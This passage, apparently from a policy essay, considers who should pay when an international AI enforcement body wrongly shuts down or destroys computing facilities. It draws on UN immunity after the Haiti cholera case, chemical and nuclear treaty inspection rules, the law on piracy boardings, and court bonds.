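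The victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN loses its immunity if it fails in its duty to offer another route to a remedy. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected the argument because, under the convention, the UN keeps its immunity unless it expressly waives it. That December Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, apologised to Haitians and proposed a $400 million programme. Governments contributed only a small part of the money, and the UN spent it on community projects instead of individual payments.

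The victims' argument has worked better against other organisations. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from a claim by two contract workers, partly because they could have gone to the agency's appeals board. In 2009 Belgium's highest court let a dismissed employee sue the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because its internal appeals procedure was not independent enough. Both were employment cases, and judges have been much less willing to apply the argument to military operations under a Security Council mandate.

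An AI enforcement body would fall between these cases. Its founders would write its immunity, so they could make it conditional on a working tribunal. If they copied the UN's wording, the company near Frankfurt whose equipment the body had wrecked would be in the same position as the Haitian victims.

### Who pays for an abusive inspection request

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with false accusations before anyone has destroyed anything. Article IX requires governments to refrain from unfounded requests for challenge inspections. If the Executive Council finds that a government abused the procedure, it must examine whether that government should pay any of the inspection's costs.

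The rule does not require the Council to make the accuser pay, and a decision to do so needs the votes of two thirds of its members. The text does not define abuse, though the term presumably excludes an honest mistake. It is also unclear whether the "financial implications" include the inspected factory's lost production or only the inspectors' expenses. There have been no challenge inspections so far, so nobody has had to settle these questions.

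A company whose secrets leak during an inspection has less protection. Under the convention's annex on confidentiality, the organisation is not liable if its staff reveal a company's secrets, although the Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity from prosecution after a serious breach. An AI developer would find this unacceptable, because a copied model could be worth more than the inspected building.

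The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, has stronger penalties. If its executive council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, the council can charge the accuser for the preparations. It can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or sit on the council. A rich government would probably worry more about losing those rights than about the bill.

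### Paying for mistakes in AI enforcement

The MIRI draft agreement does not provide compensation for mistaken action, but the law of the sea offers a model. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if it reasonably suspects piracy. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss, even if the navy acted reasonably, provided the ship did nothing to justify the suspicion. Navies have continued to board ships under this rule.

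Members of an AI treaty could pay into a compensation fund, perhaps in proportion to their share of the world's AI chips, and wrongly accused owners could claim from it without proving that anyone was at fault. Suppose the metalworks in Kazakhstan housed 20,000 H100 chips doing lawful work. If the chips rented for 2 dollars an hour each, a week without power would cost about 6.7 million dollars. Replacing the chips after a strike would cost about 625 million dollars at 2025 prices. The fund could cover several mistaken shutdowns a year, but a single mistaken strike might empty it.

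The main drawback is that the accuser would pay only its share, so it would have less reason to be careful than if it paid alone. A government that contributed a quarter of the fund would bear about 156 million dollars of that 625 million, and the other members, who had accused nobody, would pay the rest. Members might also refuse to pay once a large bill arrived, as they did over Haiti, so the fund would need to collect contributions in advance. Following the rule for ships, the fund could also pay less, or nothing, to an owner who had refused a fair offer of inspection.

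The founding treaty could waive the body's immunity so that anyone it harmed could sue it. If every country's courts could hear these claims, a hostile government could paralyse the body by encouraging claims at home. The treaty could prevent this by sending all claims to one tribunal, just as the EU's own courts decide claims against the EU. But the waiver would not cover a state that carried out the attack itself, as the MIRI draft expects states to do. Al-Shifa's owner lost in the attacking government's own courts because of defences that a treaty body's waiver would not have removed. States would also have to accept the tribunal's jurisdiction over their own operations, which the United States and China would probably resist.

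A government that asked for a disabling measure could deposit money as a bond, which it would lose if a tribunal found its accusation reckless. American judges normally require security from a party that wants a temporary restraining order, and English courts usually require a claimant who wants a freezing order to promise to pay for any loss if the order proves wrong.

In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that, under English law, a public regulator trying to freeze the assets of suspected fraudsters did not normally have to make that promise. A private claimant is protecting its own money, whereas a regulator has a duty to the public and might hold back if a mistake could drain its budget. This objection is much stronger when the danger is a weapon or an uncontrollable AI. Berger was weighing a factory against a possible gas attack on New York, and few people would want fear of a lawsuit to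 decide that question. Governments are already too nervous to ask for chemical inspections that cost them almost nothing. A fixed deposit would also mean little to the United States but would deter a small country with good evidence from coming forward.

Scaling the deposit to national income would deal with that last problem. How much the deposit discourages justified accusations depends on when the accuser loses it. If the accuser loses it only for recklessness, and the common fund pays for honest mistakes, a government with reasonable evidence risks little. But a tribunal would need to see the accuser's intelligence file to tell recklessness from an honest mistake, and the accuser might refuse to hand it over. The treaty could treat refusal as grounds for losing the deposit, although a government protecting a valuable source might accept that loss.

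Compensation could also make justified action easier. A host government is more likely to let inspectors cut the power if it knows an innocent company will be paid, and a judge may be more willing to approve a shutdown on incomplete evidence. This argument does not apply to deaths, or to a business that closes permanently before it is paid.
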